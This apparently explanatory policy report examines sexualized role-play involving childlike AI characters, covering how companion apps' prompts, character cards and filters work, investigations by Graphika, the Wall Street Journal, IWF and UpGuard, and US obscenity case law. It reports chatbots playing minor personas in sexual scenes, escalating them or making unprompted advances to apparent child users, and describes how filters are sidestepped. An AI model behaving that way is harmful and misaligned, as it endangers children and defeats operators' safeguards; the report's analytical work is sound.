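# Policies for sexualized role-play involving childlike AI characters

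## What sexual role-play with AI characters is, and which cases are at issue

Sexual role-play with an AI character is an interactive story, told in text, voice or images, in which a user and a character played by an AI model take part in a sexual scene. People do this on companion apps, which are built for ongoing conversation with invented characters, and on general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of the characters are children. Others have no stated age but appear in a school classroom, are adults who look or talk like children, or are adults who pretend to be children as part of the scene. The role-play need not depict a real child, and much of it is text that a private individual and an AI model write together. What a law or a company can sensibly forbid depends a good deal on how the products work.

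*Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British study of chatbots and violence against women and girls, sorts chatbots into general-purpose assistants, companions designed for one lasting relationship (Replika is the best known), and character platforms such as Character.AI and Chub AI, where users write and share characters. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) has one category for companions designed for flirting and sexual role-play and another for mixed use. These labels reflect how products are marketed more than how people use them. *AI Chatbots* (2026), written for the Virginia legislature by its technology commission, JCOTS, concludes that separating companions from other chatbots has no policy benefit, because the same underlying technology produces the risks. *Invisible No More* likewise reports role-play of abuse on all three of its product types.

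### How a role-play product works

An AI character runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. The model takes on a particular character because of text that the software places before the conversation. Part of this text is the system prompt, which gives standing instructions about behaviour, tone and limits. On a character platform, the rest comes from a character card, which describes the character's name, history and manner.

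A character card can be very short. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected 5.76 million cards from Character.AI between April and August 2025 for *Caught in a Mafia Romance*. The site required only a name and a greeting, and the tagline, description and longer definition were optional. New characters were public by default. The greeting usually opens the chat and often gives the user a role too, such as a classmate or an employee.

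When the user sends a message, the software combines it with the system prompt, the card and the conversation so far into one long text and passes that to the model, which generates a reply. The software adds the reply to the history and sends the whole text again at the next turn. The model has only this text and its training to work from, so the card affects every reply. But a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and in a long conversation the software has to drop or condense old messages. If a user mentioned a character's age early on, that fact may be missing from the text by the time it matters. Replies also vary from one run to the next. JCOTS notes that even developers cannot know in advance how a chatbot will answer a given prompt.

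One filter checks the user's message before the model receives it, and another checks the model's reply before the user sees it. A filter may be a list of banned words or a classifier, which is a second model that categorizes or scores content. Some operators also screen cards when authors submit them, though not always well. Kieserman and colleagues reported a Character.AI card that presented its character as sexually attracted to children, and found it still online several months later.

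Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent questions about this to four companion services in October 2025 and published a summary in March 2026. The table draws on eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* and covers July to September 2025. "Fine-tuned" models are existing models that someone trained further for a purpose, and "community" models are ones that hobbyists and open-source developers altered and shared. The last two columns show the share of each service's models covered by checks for new child sexual exploitation and abuse material.

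| Service | Models in use | Prompts checked | Outputs checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 33% its own, 52% commercial fine-tuned, 15% community fine-tuned | All | All in scope |
| Chai | 44% its own, 22% commercial unmodified, 33% commercial fine-tuned | 33% (22% unchecked) | 22% (11% unchecked) |
| Chub AI | All community fine-tuned | 56%, by word list alone | None |
| Nomi | 17% its own, 67% commercial unmodified, 17% community fine-tuned | 67% | 50% |

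eSafety put several of Chai's models out of scope, and an outside partner hosted one more and, by Chai's account, checked its prompts but not its outputs. All of these are the companies' own answers, which eSafety did not test, and a check that exists may still work badly. Chub AI has since withdrawn from Australia. Even so, the spread is wide for services that offer much the same thing.

### Who controls which part

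Four parties shape each scene. The model developer chooses the training data and trains the model to refuse certain requests. The operator, the business that builds the product, picks the model, writes the system prompt, sets the filters and decides which cards to host. The card author writes the persona, and the user writes one side of the role-play.

Different rules bind developers, operators, card authors and users. A developer's usage policy binds the operators who buy access to its model, and an operator's terms of service bind card authors and users. Neither binds anyone who hasn't agreed to it. Criminal law can apply to anyone, but its offences tend to concern particular acts, such as possessing or publishing something, and it is often unclear which of the four committed the act.

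The chain also breaks easily. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can cut off an operator who ignores the policy. But if it releases the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can alter the model and run it without a filter. A person who does this at home is both operator and user, constrained only by the criminal law and whatever refusals remain from the model's training. McGlynn and colleagues also describe cards that an author writes on one site, shares through a second and runs on a third, so no single company sees the whole process.

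Users disagree about who is responsible for a character's unwelcome behaviour. In the Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues read, some people blamed the platform, some blamed the card's author, and some asked what the user had done to provoke it. Some card authors put disclaimers in their characters' greetings. Users also collectively influence the model, since Character.AI, Chai and Nomi all told eSafety that they used past conversations for fine-tuning.

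### Five situations

People use "role-play with minors" for at least five different things:

1. A character stated to be a child. The card or the dialogue gives an age under 18.
2. An implied minor. Nobody gives an age, but the context (a school year, say) puts the character under 18.
3. An adult character who is childlike or engaged in age play. A childlike character has the appearance, speech or behaviour of a child, whatever the stated age. In age play the character is an adult within the story too, and pretends to be a child.
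4. A character modelled on a real child.
5. A user who is a minor, whatever the age of the character.

A rule based only on stated ages would miss many cases. Kieserman and colleagues analysed the 1,468 most popular English-language cards and 1,000 chosen at random. Only 23 percent of the popular cards and 16 percent of the random ones gave any age. Of the cards that gave one, 21 percent in the popular sample and 28 percent in the random sample included a character aged 13 to 17, and 4 percent in each sample included a character under 13. Overall, roughly one card in twenty had a character whose stated age was 13 to 17. A school or other educational setting appeared in 20 percent of the popular cards and 14 percent of the random ones. Some characters in these settings are teachers or university students, but many must be implied minors.

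None of this shows that the scenes were sexual. The same study classed 63 percent of the popular cards and 51 percent of the random ones as setting up an intimate relationship, but its "intimate" category included everything from marriages to secret crushes. It also counted age and intimacy separately, so the figures don't show how often the two overlapped. A teenage character doesn't imply an adult user either. Character.AI admitted users from age 13 at the time, and the researchers read the teenage characters and classroom settings as signs of a young audience. A 15-year-old writing a romance about 15-year-olds is a matter of user safety, the fifth kind of problem on the list. That case calls for age checks and a different product more than for a rule about fiction.

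Childlike adult characters are harder to classify. Age play between characters who are plainly adults involves no child, even within the story. But an author can also give an adult age to a character who is a child in every other respect, and the stated age then makes very little difference. Company rules and some laws try to separate these cases, with mixed success.

If a character is modelled on a real child, or the user is a minor, the conduct can injure an actual child. That changes the legal position, and most of the argument about whether to forbid pure fiction no longer applies. This report considers these cases only where they change the answer for invented characters.

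The user can also play the minor in a scene. Cards often assign the user a role, so a check limited to the persona's description will miss an adult persona paired with a user playing a pupil.

### How role-play differs from a finished story or picture

Unlike a novel, which has an author and is complete before anyone judges it, role-play is written in turns by the user and the model, and the model's lines may contain things the user did not ask for. McGlynn and colleagues call this co-production and give it considerable moral weight because, in their view, the chatbot performs the abuse with the user. They use the word "role-play" freely but call the category "simulated" abuse, because "play" suggests something harmless. Someone who doubts that a text generator performs anything can still accept the narrower point that the user and the company's product share authorship.

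Sexual role-play with an AI character is also private. Usually the only reader is the user who wanted it, so there are no other readers to complain, as there are with a published story. Regulation designed for shared content suits it poorly. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, guidance from the UK communications regulator, the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot that only interacts with its own user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

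A scene can also change partway through. A family or school story may turn sexual after an hour, or a new detail may establish that one of the apparent adults in a sexual scene is 16. Sometimes the model introduces the change. Some of the Reddit users in Kieserman and colleagues' study complained that characters became flirtatious unprompted, including in stories about parents and children, although complaints about too little sexual content were far more common. An operator therefore has to judge each message without knowing how the story will continue. Filters that assess messages one at a time do this poorly because, as McGlynn and colleagues point out, every message can fall below a classifier's threshold while the conversation as a whole is clearly harmful.

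### Text and images

Much of the law depends on whether the material is words or pictures. In US federal law, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means visual depictions only, while the Australian category can include written text. The same scene can therefore be a serious offence as a generated picture but, in some countries, lawful or of uncertain legality as prose.

Products often combine text and images. A service may show a drawn portrait beside the chat, generate pictures of the character on request and offer voice calls, so a user can move from text to image with a single message. In text, the words establish a character's age, but a picture also suggests an age, which may contradict the character card. Complaints may mainly concern pictures. Chub AI told eSafety that all 47 confirmed reports of child abuse material it received in the quarter concerned drawings and came from trusted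 flaggers, which are outside bodies with recognized expertise. McGlynn and colleagues expect visual interaction to become dominant as the technology improves, which would bring more role-play under the stricter rules for images.

### How many people do this

General chatbot use is easy to measure. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two thirds of adults also use them. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 81 percent of 11- to 17-year-olds and 64 percent of adults had used one within six months. Among users aged 8 to 17, 9 percent had turned to a chatbot for company or someone to talk to. In the United States, JCOTS cites a 2026 Pew survey in which 14 percent of adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support.

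Figures for companion apps are much less reliable. eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 found that 8 percent had ever used an AI companion. Kieserman and colleagues cite an estimate of 72 percent for American teenagers in 2025, and Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) reports four in five for Britons aged 18 to 24. Most of the gap probably comes from how companions are defined, since nationality and age can hardly explain a difference that large. eSafety counted companions separately from assistants such as ChatGPT, and its figure was 79 percent when it combined the two.

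The most direct figure on sexual use is Autonomy's finding that one in ten of the young people reported intimate or sexual interactions with an AI companion. McGlynn and colleagues cite an analysis of a million ChatGPT logs in which sexual role-play made up over 12 percent of queries, but those logs are more than two years old and cover one general chatbot. *Me and My Bot* (2026), a study of companion communities on Reddit, found that sexual role-play was the main subject of under 8 percent of posts about relationships with chatbots. The study claims only that users rarely write posts about it, and they may well keep the subject out of public forums, some of which ban explicit material. *State of AI* (2026), which analysed over 100 trillion tokens (word fragments) of traffic through the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that creative role-play was disproportionately popular, but that category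 is much broader than sexual scenes.

These sources count different things (people, queries, posts and tokens), so their percentages cannot be combined. None measures how much sexual role-play involves childlike characters. The available evidence on that question is mostly counts of the characters on offer. For example, a 2025 tally by the research firm Graphika, cited by McGlynn and colleagues, found more than ten thousand personas presented as sexualized minors.

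## What investigators found on companion apps

*Character Flaws*, a March 2025 report by the network analysis firm Graphika, found more than ten thousand sexualized minor personas, almost all of them on Chub AI. Graphika searched five of the busiest sites for user-made characters: Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI. Its analysts adapted their search terms to each site and looked for characters active as of January 31, 2025. On Chub AI, they found 7,140 characters labeled as sexualized girls and about 4,000 labeled as underage characters in sexual scenarios. They found over 100 on the other four sites combined.

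That means about 99 percent of the total were on Chub AI. Some characters may have had both labels. Graphika does not say how many, but the overlap is probably small, since one much above 1,200 would bring the total below ten thousand.

The analysts counted labels and did not chat with any of the personas, so their figures show what card authors advertised but not how the model responded to users. An author might add a misleading label to attract traffic, and Graphika reports that other authors disguise a minor character's age. Chub AI's characters were unusually easy to count because the site let authors label them openly. A site that forbids such labels may host characters that a search would not find, so the figure for the other four sites is best read as a minimum.

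A rough estimate suggests the true number could be well above that minimum. If about one Character.AI card in twenty gives an age of 13 to 17, as in Kieserman and colleagues' random sample, their 5.76 million cards include more than 250,000 such characters. Most may not be sexual, but if one in a hundred were, Character.AI alone would have had over 2,500 sexual characters with a stated age of 13 to 17.

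Some of the cards advertised that they worked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Graphika did not test whether those models would play the characters, so the advertisements are evidence of what the cards' creators wanted, and perhaps got, from the models. McGlynn and colleagues argue that the advertisements at least put the models' developers on notice.

Graphika also collected six months of posts from eight Reddit forums, taking the 20,000 with the most engagement from each. Users broadly agreed that people under 18 should stay off adult platforms, but they disagreed about characters who are minors, which some considered unacceptable. Contributors to a technology board on the anonymous forum 4chan showed little concern. Character creators ran competitions and took commissions, so some of the characters were written for an audience.

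### Chub AI before and after the count

Krebs on Security (2024) quotes a January 2024 *Fortune* article that counted more than 500 sexual scenarios with minors on Chub AI. Krebs also reports that the site dropped a category of deliberately disturbing characters in autumn 2024. Graphika's count about four months later shows that the characters remained on the site after the category was removed. *Fortune* and Graphika used different methods, so their counts can't establish a growth rate.

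When McGlynn and colleagues checked the site again on February 5, 2026, its character-creation menu still suggested several labels for children, without any warning, alongside labels for incest and rape. Their executive summary attributes this menu to Character.AI, but the chapter that presents the evidence, including a dated screenshot, places it on Chub AI. Chub AI received 11.3 million visits in January 2026. By then it had faced two years of critical reporting, and its main visible concession had been to leave Australia after the regulator's inquiries.

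### Conversations with minor personas

The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) describes hundreds of test conversations with Meta AI, the company's assistant, and with characters that users had built on Meta's platforms. In some tests, the reporters posed as teenagers. In others, an adult user talked to a persona that presented itself as a minor. Reporters found that these personas would take part in sexual conversations and sometimes escalate them.

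The Journal reviewed user-made companions that Meta had approved and recommended as popular, and found that the vast majority would engage in sexual scenarios with adults. One companion gave its age as 12. In February 2025 the newspaper sent Meta transcripts from a sexualized persona presented as a school pupil, and the persona was still available two months later. People familiar with the matter said staff had warned that an exemption for romantic role-play would give adults access to sexualized underage personas, and had lobbied to stop characters from impersonating minors.

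Meta called the Journal's tests manipulative and unrepresentative, and the use "so manufactured" as to be hypothetical. This objection is partly fair as a point about frequency, because the Journal chose its conversations and gave no failure rate. Hundreds of chats would also be a tiny sample of Meta's traffic even if chosen at random. The objection is a weaker defence of the personas, since ordinary users had made them and Meta had recommended some of them.

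Most of Meta's changes protected underage users. The company barred teenagers' accounts from sexual role-play with Meta AI and restricted explicit audio in celebrity voices. Some user-made characters that had been underage began to describe themselves as ageless, though not consistently. When the article appeared in April 2025, adults could still engage in romantic role-play with characters that described themselves as high-school age.

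State attorneys general cited the findings in a letter to Meta dated May 27, 2025, which the South Carolina Attorney General (2025) published. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, groups the case with a later Reuters report on Meta's internal chatbot rules.

Botify AI, a companion app run by Ex-Human, had a similar problem in early 2025. A journalist found underage characters that engaged in sexually suggestive chat. The app was promoting them as featured characters, and they had received millions of likes. Botify AI removed them after the journalist asked about them, but other underage characters remained. Its chief executive said that the filters meant to stop users from creating such characters do not always work and called this a challenge for the whole industry, but faulty filters hardly explain why the app promoted the characters.

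### A childlike adult: Ani

Ani, an animated companion in the style of Japanese cartoons, is a different case because its stated age is 22. Elon Musk's company xAI added it to its chatbot Grok in July 2025. Desmarais (2025) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok releases two new 'AI companions,' including an anime girlfriend* that an employee of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American advocacy group, needed only "minimal testing" to get the character to describe itself as a child in a sexual context. The employee had not yet turned on Ani's explicit mode.

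*OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots* (National Center on Sexual Exploitation, 2025) repeats the group's finding but does not report how many attempts the employee made or what the prompts were. A test by one employee of an organization that campaigns against pornography is weak evidence of how Ani usually behaves, but a single conversation is enough to show that the model did not always keep to the character's stated age. If a model can abandon a character's age mid-scene, checking the character card is not a sufficient safeguard.

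Desmarais's article also includes a defence of Ani, written by the Grok chatbot rather than xAI, that cites age authentication and parental controls. The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* says users pass the age check by entering a birth year that makes them over 18. Even a strict age check would control only who talks to Ani, not how childlike the character can become.

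### Images on a chatbot site

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them taken down, described one chatbot site in *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* (2025). Between June 1 and August 7, 2025, its analysts confirmed 17 reports of AI-generated abuse images on the site, which the foundation has not named. The site was on the open web and looked like an ordinary adult service, but visitors who arrived by a particular route saw a different version, where the images advertised characters. Both the site's creators and its users had made chatbots for it.

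Ninety-four percent of the images fell into the least severe of the three categories that UK courts use for sentencing. In 82 percent of the reports the children appeared to be 11 to 13, and one report concerned a younger child. Text stored with the images included the prompts used to generate them, and analysts concluded that the people who wrote the prompts intended to produce abuse material. The prompts are stronger evidence of intent than a label on a character card. However, the evidence comes from a single site, and 17 reports are too few to generalize the percentages to other chatbot sites.

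The analysts did not generate any images themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation (2026) later explained that its legal remit did not let it test whether the chatbots produced the pictures. It also covers only visual material, so it did not assess the written role-play, although analysts recorded that the characters invited users into scenarios of child abuse. The foundation passed its findings to the police. Because it withheld the site's name, outsiders cannot check whether the service is still running.

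Analysts have since found chatbot pages showing images of confirmed abuse victims. Because the images show real children, arguments about fiction do not apply to these pages.

### Leaked conversations

All of these investigators chose what to look at. Leaks show what users do when they don't expect anyone to be watching, and researchers were able to calculate a rate from one leak. In March 2025, the security firm UpGuard (2025) was studying llama.cpp, free software for running language models on one's own machine. About 400 servers running it were visible on the internet at any one time, and 117 exposed users' prompts. Most of the prompts were trivial or empty. Three servers held long erotic role-plays, and two of those received new material constantly.

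UpGuard copied the exposed text from the two busy servers once a minute for 24 hours and removed duplicates, which left 952 messages. The researchers distinguished scenarios by comparing the first 100 characters of each message, where the standing instructions usually appear. They counted 108 scenarios, five of which involved children described as aged 7 to 12.

Five in 108 scenarios is 4.6 percent. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of all sexual role-play, so small a count would be compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 10 percent. The sample was not random, because the scenarios came from two badly secured servers on one day, running openly available models that attract people who want few restrictions. Nobody could identify the services behind the servers, according to *Wired*'s account of the leak, reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The investigators also counted scenarios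 rather than messages or users, so one person could have written all five, and the five could account for much more or much less than 4.6 percent of the traffic.

An earlier leak was larger but yielded no rate. A hacker stole a database of users' interactions from Muah.ai, a site for making uncensored sexual companions. 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that many users had tried to generate child abuse material there. The prompts prove that users asked for this material, but not that the model complied.

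### Tests by adults posing as children

Several widely reported tests concern a different risk, harm to children who use the apps. The advocacy group ParentsTogether and a partner organization had adults use Character.AI through accounts registered as children's, and logged 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours, or about one every four and a half minutes. Newser's *AI Celeb Chatbots Engaged in Risky Chats With Teens* reports that the testers sometimes pushed the characters to see how they would respond, but that some characters made sexual advances unprompted. Character.AI said it had removed the characters, and disputed how the test accounts were set up.

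The 669 interactions cover many kinds of harm and are evidence about what a child might encounter on the service. In the sexual interactions, the apparent child is the user, and the character may well be an adult. But news coverage often reports such tests together with findings about childlike characters.

Much of the work by Common Sense Media, an American group that rates products for families, concerns teenage users rather than childlike characters. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Grok with accounts representing users aged 13 to 17 and rated the overall risk unacceptable. Its summary says that Grok's companions engaged in erotic role-play with teen users. McGlynn and colleagues describe the group's earlier tests of Character.AI, in which protections that applied to teenagers' accounts in text were apparently missing in voice mode. One of the group's findings does concern characters.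 The Internet Watch Foundation cites a 2025 test in which a chatbot could be encouraged to role-play the sexual abuse of minors. That single result shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often it occurs.

### What became of the services

Character.AI has changed the most, largely because of its young users. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for people under 18. In early 2026 it settled several lawsuits over claims that it had pushed teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

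Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that 42 attorneys general then moved to block the sale over privacy concerns, saying that the company held chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a new company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. Disney separately won a licence to some of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million.

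*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the service will continue operating, adult users will keep their characters and chat histories, and accounts and data belonging to users under 18 will not transfer. A court hearing is set for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close the sale around the end of the month. The buyer promises to maintain existing safety standards but makes no specific commitment about which characters it will host.

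Grok's legal trouble in late 2026 is mainly about pictures. The Associated Press' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) describes suits by two attorneys general against several of Musk's companies over sexualized images, not Ani's behaviour in conversation.

Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026) reports that Apple will require companion apps offering romantic or sexual interaction to have an 18+ rating by January 12, 2027. Because the rating concerns the age of users, an app could comply and still offer adults a childlike character.

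### How common it is

Thousands of characters presented as sexualized minors were available in early 2025, mostly on one site, and people used at least some of them heavily. Five Chub AI cards that Graphika reproduced displayed between 20,000 and 109,000 chats each. Graphika picked those cards as examples, so they are probably not typical, and a "chat" could be one message or a long-running story. Neither the chat counters nor Chub AI's 11.3 million monthly visits, which cover the whole site, show how many different people used these characters.

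Figures for sexual use in general don't help much in estimating how common role-play with childlike characters is. Bell (2026), in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think*, relays a report that sexual uses account for "well over half" of Grok's traffic, but this figure does not separate out childlike characters. Multiplying it by UpGuard's 4.6 percent would be meaningless because the two figures describe different products and users.

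No published study reports how much of the sexual role-play on any major service involves childlike characters, or how many adults seek it out. Scenes with implied minors, and scenes in which the user plays the child, are even harder to count. There is also no good estimate of how often the model, rather than the user, introduces the childlike element.

Operators are much better placed than outside investigators to find out how old characters appear to be in chats, because they can have access to the conversations. The developer of Seewa AI, a companion app with nearly 400 users, showed The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that he could read his users' chats from his laptop. All of his characters are listed as over 18. A larger operator could draw a random sample of conversations, have trained reviewers classify the characters' apparent ages, and publish the totals without releasing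 any chats. This would raise privacy problems, but it would measure behaviour directly, unlike a search of character labels.

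## United States law: obscenity, images without a real child, and written text

Federal child pornography law covers only pictures, and almost always pictures of real children, so role-play with invented characters mostly falls under obscenity law. Obscenity law is older and vaguer, and courts developed it mainly for adult pornography.

Distributing obscene images of an invented child is a serious federal crime, but someone who only keeps such images at home has a constitutional defence, which a federal appeals court upheld in August 2026. It is less clear how the law applies to written role-play, because prosecutors have brought few cases over text and apparently none over a chatbot's replies.

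### Obscenity and the home

The First Amendment protects most sexual expression but not obscenity. The current test comes from *Miller v. California*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1973. Kinsley (2026), in *The Myth Revisited*, a survey of obscenity prosecutions since 2015, sets out its three parts. A prosecutor must prove all of them:

1. An average person, judging by the community's present standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex (roughly, a shameful or morbid one).
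2. The work shows or describes sexual conduct, as state law defines it, in a patently offensive way.
3. The work as a whole has no serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Age is not part of this test. A jury may well find a scene more offensive because one of the characters is a child, but prosecutors don't have to prove any character's age under the general obscenity statutes. Giving a childlike character an adult age doesn't automatically protect the author either.

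The obscenity test is hard to apply to role-play because jurors must judge the work as a whole, and it is unclear whether the work is a single reply, one conversation, or everything a user and a character have written together. A long family drama with two explicit messages might be lawful if judged as a whole but obscene if those messages are judged alone. Lower courts also disagree about which community's standards apply to material on the internet.

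*Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) limits what the government can do about obscene material at home. Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), a reprint of the August 2026 appeals court opinion, recounts the case. Police found three reels of obscene film in a man's house, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state's broad power over obscenity does not extend to mere possession in the privacy of the home. Georgia had argued that it was protecting the man's mind, but the Court did not consider that a legitimate concern of the state.

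The Court has kept this right narrow. People may possess obscene material at home, but they have no right to buy it, import it for their own use or carry it across state lines.

In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Court held that states can ban the sale of sexual material showing real children even if it is not obscene, because making it involves abusing a child and its circulation adds to the harm. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) allowed states to ban possessing such material at home as well. Police had found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in the defendant's house, and he relied on *Stanley*. The Court distinguished that case because Ohio was trying to protect the victims and destroy the market for the pictures, not regulate the viewer's mind.

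*Ferber* and *Osborne* concerned images of real children, but Congress soon tried to extend the same legal treatment to images made without a real child.

### Why the 1996 ban on virtual images failed

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 added two kinds of material to the federal definition of child pornography. One was any image that "is, or appears to be," of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The other was any sexual image that someone had advertised or described in a way that "conveys the impression" of showing a minor. The US Supreme Court struck down both additions in *Ashcroft, Attorney General, et al. v. Free Speech Coalition et al* (2002).

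The "appears to be" ban fit neither of the established exceptions to free speech. It did not follow *Miller*, because prosecutors did not have to prove that an image was prurient, offensive or worthless. The Court noted that teenage sexual activity is a fact of life and an old theme in art, and that a single explicit scene does not determine the merit of a whole work. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, a case summary by the American free speech group FIRE, names the films *Traffic* and *American Beauty* as works at risk. The ban also did not fit *Ferber*, because making a picture of an imaginary child does not involve abusing a real one.

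The phrase also covered adults, so the ban applied to a film with a young-looking 25-year-old actor even though no child was involved. The same reasoning applies to childlike adult characters. Unless the material is obscene, the government can't ban it merely because an adult in it resembles a child.

The "conveys the impression" provision had a different flaw. It applied to the material itself, so a person could be guilty of possessing an ordinary adult film because someone earlier in the chain of distribution had put a misleading label on the box.

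The government offered four practical reasons for the ban. One was that abusers might use virtual images to seduce children. The Court replied that the government can't forbid adults to have something just because it might reach a child. Another was that the images encourage paedophiles to offend. The Court found only a remote connection between the images and child abuse, and held that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify banning speech.

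Third, the government argued that it could not eliminate the market for real abuse images while virtual ones circulated. The Court thought this implausible because, if the two were interchangeable, few producers would risk prison by abusing a child when a computer image would sell as well. Finally, the government argued that convincing fakes would make it hard to prove that a real image was real. The Court answered that the government can't suppress lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

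Later technology has strengthened this last argument the most. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result in 2002 but wrote that if prosecutors ever became unable to prove that images showed real children, the government might have a compelling reason to restrict some lawful images.

*Ashcroft* did not rule on the 1996 act's ban on "morphed" pictures, in which someone alters an innocent photograph of a real child, because the challengers did not contest that provision. According to a background memo for the North Dakota Legislature, courts have consistently read federal law to prohibit altered sexual images of an identifiable minor. A companion app therefore faces much greater legal risk if it generates pictures of a character modelled on a real child than if the character is invented.

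### Congress's second attempt

Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which created section 1466A of the federal criminal code. The section's main provision covers obscene visual depictions "of any kind" that show a minor in sexually explicit conduct, including drawings, cartoons, photographs and computer images. The minor need not exist. Congress fixed the main defect of the 1996 act by requiring that the depiction be obscene.

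Producing, distributing or receiving such an image carries five to twenty years in prison, and simple possession carries up to ten. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the Eighth Circuit rejected an argument that the child must be real and held that a reasonable jury could find the anime images in the case appealed to a prurient interest.

A second branch of section 1466A is closer to the old law. It covers images that appear to show a minor in certain graphic acts, and prosecutors need to prove only that the image lacks serious value, not the other two parts of the *Miller* test. A federal district court in Iowa held this branch unconstitutional in *United States v. Handley* (2008), a case about manga. Prosecutors now have good reason to rely on the main branch and prove all three parts of the test.

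The character's age matters under the statute, unlike under the general obscenity laws. A drawn or generated figure has no birth record, so jurors have to decide from the picture and its context whether it depicts a minor. A caption that gives an adult age is evidence, but jurors may disbelieve it.

### *United States v. Anderegg*

In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what looked like AI-generated abuse images to a minor. Police traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his Wisconsin home. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Anderegg*, a summary for law students, his devices held more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of which showed children in sexual conduct. Prosecutors allege that he made them on his laptop with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download.

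A grand jury indicted Anderegg on four counts under federal obscenity law: producing the images, distributing them, possessing them, and transferring obscene matter to a child under 16. He asked the district court to dismiss the production and possession charges. The judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government appealed.

On August 25, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, affirmed the dismissal. Lee (2026) wrote *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* for a unanimous three-judge panel. The government had conceded that none of the charged images showed an actual child or could be linked to one. The ruling is "as applied", so the possession offence remains law and is unconstitutional only on facts like Anderegg's. The other three counts remain.

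The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's possession was linked to interstate commerce. His laptop had crossed state lines, and he had downloaded the software from the internet. The panel answered that the films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The commerce requirement gives Congress jurisdiction, but the government was still punishing a man for what he had at home. The government also argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material about adults, but the panel found that the decision was based on where the material was kept, not on its content.

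The remaining question was whether virtual images resemble real abuse images closely enough for the exception in *Osborne* to apply. The government argued that virtual images help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real images and make real cases harder to prove. According to the opinion on Law.co, the Supreme Court had already rejected all of these arguments in *Ashcroft* (2002). That decision left room for proof of a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to abuse, but the government offered little new evidence. The panel had misgivings about the result but said it was not free to depart from precedent.

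The panel was probably right about its own duty, but its reasoning has a weak point. *Ashcroft* concerned a law that banned images whether or not they were obscene, so the Court was protecting speech that adults had a right to make and sell. The indictment describes Anderegg's images as obscene, and nobody has a right to sell obscene images. This difference matters most for the argument about proof. In 2002 the Court answered that the government may not suppress lawful speech to catch unlawful speech, but that answer is weaker when the government can already ban the images outside the home. The Supreme Court could distinguish the cases on this ground without overruling *Stanley* or *Ashcroft*.

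In a separate opinion, two of the three judges, Lee and Kolar, asked the Supreme Court for guidance and raised a point that prosecutors had not. Researchers have found hundreds of real abuse images in a major dataset for training image generators, so demand for AI images might create demand for real ones. If someone proved that, *Osborne* would become much more relevant. The record in this case contained too little evidence to decide the question.

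PACT, an American child protection group, makes a similar point about training data in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally Protected* and urges the Supreme Court to revisit its 2002 decision. Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Court to clarify the law. No report of a rehearing or Supreme Court petition had appeared by early December 2026. The government's usual 90-day deadline for seeking Supreme Court review passed on November 23, but a justice can extend it by up to 60 days, and news of a filing can lag.

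*Anderegg* may protect fewer people than the headlines suggested. The man in *Stanley* possessed films and was not charged with making them, but someone who uses an image generator at home makes the pictures they keep. The district judge let the production count stand, and that decision was not before the Seventh Circuit. If production at home remains a crime, AI users would commit an offence by creating images they have a right to keep, so the right would have little practical value for them. The trial or a later appeal may have to settle this.

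### Written stories

Section 1466A covers only visual depictions, so it does not apply to role-play in text. But the Supreme Court held in *Kaplan v. California* (1973), a case about a book without pictures, that words alone can be obscene. The older federal obscenity statutes apply to text. Section 1462, for example, makes it a crime to send obscene matter between states, including by an "interactive computer service", and it covers books, letters and other writing.

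Four federal prosecutions show how the government has used these laws against written fiction about child abuse:

- Dwight Whorley used a computer at a Virginia state employment office to receive obscene cartoons and to exchange emails that contained only text. A jury convicted him over both, and over images of real children. The Fourth Circuit upheld the convictions in 2008 and rejected the argument that text can't be obscene.
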